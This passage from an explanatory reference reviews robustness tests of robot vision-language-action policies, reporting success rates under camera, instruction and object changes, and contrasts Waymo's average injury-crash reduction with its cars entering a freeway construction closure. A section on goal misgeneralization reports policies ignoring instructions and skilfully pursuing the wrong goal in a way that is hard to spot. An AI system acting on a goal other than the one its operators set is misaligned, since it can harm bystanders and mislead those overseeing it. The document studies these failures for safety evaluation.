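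The largest recent experiments are on vision-language-action models, robot policies that take camera images and instructions in words as input. Many succeed in more than 90% of runs on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks whose test conditions closely resemble the training data. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed one aspect of these tasks at a time and tested ten models. The table shows the success rates of four.

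| Policy | Unchanged | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | New background | Instruction reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 92.4% | 81.5% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 80.0% | 71.8% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 78.5% | 61.0% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 67.7% | 63.3% |

The first three policies are within three points of each other under the original conditions but up to 55 points apart when the camera moves. π0-FAST has the lowest success rate without changes and the highest with a moved camera. Some changes moved the camera far around the scene or doubled its distance, although Fei and colleagues call the changes modest. The averages depend on which changes the study included, so they don't estimate success rates in a real kitchen.

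Newer models do better. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a policy that succeeds in 96.75% of LIBERO runs and, without extra training, in 80.03% of LIBERO-Plus runs. The model in *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) reaches 94.5% when the camera changes, although its developers don't consider it robust to every kind of shift.

Progress on one stress test may not carry over to another. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional demonstrations with changed conditions, which raised its LIBERO-Plus average from 67.9% to 79.5%. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) compares the same two versions on a different set of changes, where the one with the extra training succeeded in 59.2% of runs and the one without it in 59.3%.

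The newer benchmark covers 17 policies and 42 kinds of change. Twenty-two of these are in place before the run starts, and the other 20 happen during it, such as when an object moves while the robot is reaching for it. Success rates were 64% to 98% without changes, 34% to 71% with changes made beforehand, and 35% to 82% with changes during the run. A change during the run can be harder or easier for a policy than a similar change made beforehand. One policy, LingBot-VA, succeeded in 57% of runs when the receiving object was in a new position from the start, but only 29% when it moved during the run. With camera changes, it succeeded in 6% of runs when the change was made beforehand and 61% when it happened during the run.

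Policies that succeed more often under normal conditions also tend to succeed more often when conditions change. Across the benchmark's 17 policies, the rank correlation between normal success and success with changes during the run is about 0.9, and for changes made beforehand it is about 0.8. Someone who had to choose a policy using only the normal success rates would usually have chosen a fairly good one. But the benchmark's developers stress that good results under normal conditions don't guarantee robustness, and a policy that ranks high can still perform poorly when conditions change.

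Two policies that perform similarly in one set of conditions can still perform very differently in another. *MVG-WAM* (2026) compares two policies trained on the same 2,500 demonstrations in tidy scenes. They succeeded in 72.6% and 69.8% of runs in tidy scenes, but in 29.2% and 1.3% of runs in scenes with random variations.

Results for separate changes also don't show what happens when the changes occur together. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, a policy called Cosmos succeeded in 87.5% of runs with one change and 99.2% with another. If the two effects were independent, about 87% of runs with both changes would succeed, but only 12.9% did. The other four policies also fell to between 9% and 13%. The benchmark has eight tasks, and one in eight is 12.5%, so the scores may be this similar because the combination makes seven of the tasks impossible for any policy. Better evidence comes from Fei and colleagues,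 who tested OpenVLA-OFT in 2,000 runs per combination and found that pairs of changes consistently lowered its success rate more than the separate results predicted.

A stronger change does not always do more harm. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a version of the robot model GR00T succeeded less often as the camera moved further, with rates of 63%, 46% and 29% at three levels of severity. But with distracting objects, its success rate rose with severity, from 72% to 78.5% and then 81.5%. Testing only the mildest and strongest levels could therefore miss a worse result in between.

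Tests on real robots are much smaller. In *Juno* (2026), a robot arm succeeded in all 20 trials under familiar conditions, which puts the 95% upper limit on its failure rate at 14% for those conditions only. It failed in 5 of 20 trials with a new background and in 6 of 20 at a new working height.

Training on changed conditions helps if the same kinds of change occur in use. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* trained a policy with ten demonstrations on each of eight tasks and tested it on other tasks with the same five kinds of change. Average success rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. Most of the gain came from tests with obstacles in the robot's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. With a miscalibrated camera, it rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%.

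### Competent at the wrong task

A policy can also keep all its skills under new conditions but use them to pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. It happens when two goals lead to the same behaviour in training, so no one can tell from the training data which one the policy has learned.

OpenVLA-OFT seemed robust to reworded instructions, so Fei and colleagues tried giving it no instructions. On one group of LIBERO tasks, its success rate hardly changed. They then replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce", with both objects on the table. Success fell almost to zero, and recordings of the runs showed the policy still tending to carry out the original task.

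The high score for reworded instructions was therefore misleading, because a policy that ignores its instructions is perfectly robust to changes in their wording. Similarly, a controller that always outputs the same action has an unlimited verified radius. Changing the lighting or the background wouldn't have exposed the problem either, because fetching the soup was the correct behaviour in all those tests. Only a test in which the two possible goals require different actions can distinguish them.

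Such policies may not have learned a goal at all. A policy that had learned to fetch the soup should still go to the soup after it is moved. In examples from *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, policies went to where the object had usually been in training, and made the same grasping movement even when the object was gone. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), an earlier benchmark, concludes that success rates above 90% largely reflect rote memorization. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* is more cautious and says that such examples don't by themselves establish memorization as the cause. The results for moved objects also vary a lot between policies, so one explanation may not fit all of them.

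The distinction matters for safety because a robot that skilfully finds and delivers the wrong object may do more harm than one that repeats a memorized movement. Its smooth movements could also make the mistake harder to spot, whereas a robot repeating a memorized movement will often grasp at nothing, which is easy to notice. Most of the measures in this reference can detect either problem only if the specification includes the correct goal and the tests vary that goal.

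### Waymo's good record and its freeway failures

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But on November 11, California barred the cars from freeways. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) that several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

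These facts are compatible because the 82% is an average over all the miles in the analysis, and rare situations barely affect it. Suppose one mile in 10,000 involves a closure or something equally unusual, and the cars cause injuries there at 18 times the human rate. If the reduction everywhere else is 82%, the overall reduction is still 81.8%. The cars may do much better than this at real closures, but the average can't show whether they do.

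The injury figure also doesn't measure whether cars stay out of closed construction sites. Waymo says the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they wouldn't have changed the figure even if they had happened during the period it covers. Driving into a closed site is still an important failure, and the next car to do it might hit a worker.

The number of miles is also less reassuring about such failures than it seems. If all the cars run the same software, they are likely to fail in the same situations, and several cars did enter the closure. A million miles without incident on open roads provide almost no evidence about how the fleet handles road closures.

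California's ban didn't apply to city streets, where Waymo's cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week in mid-November. Restricting the cars this way is reasonable when their average performance is good but they are known to handle some situations badly, because it reduces their exposure to those situations. One can support the restriction and still accept the 82% figure.
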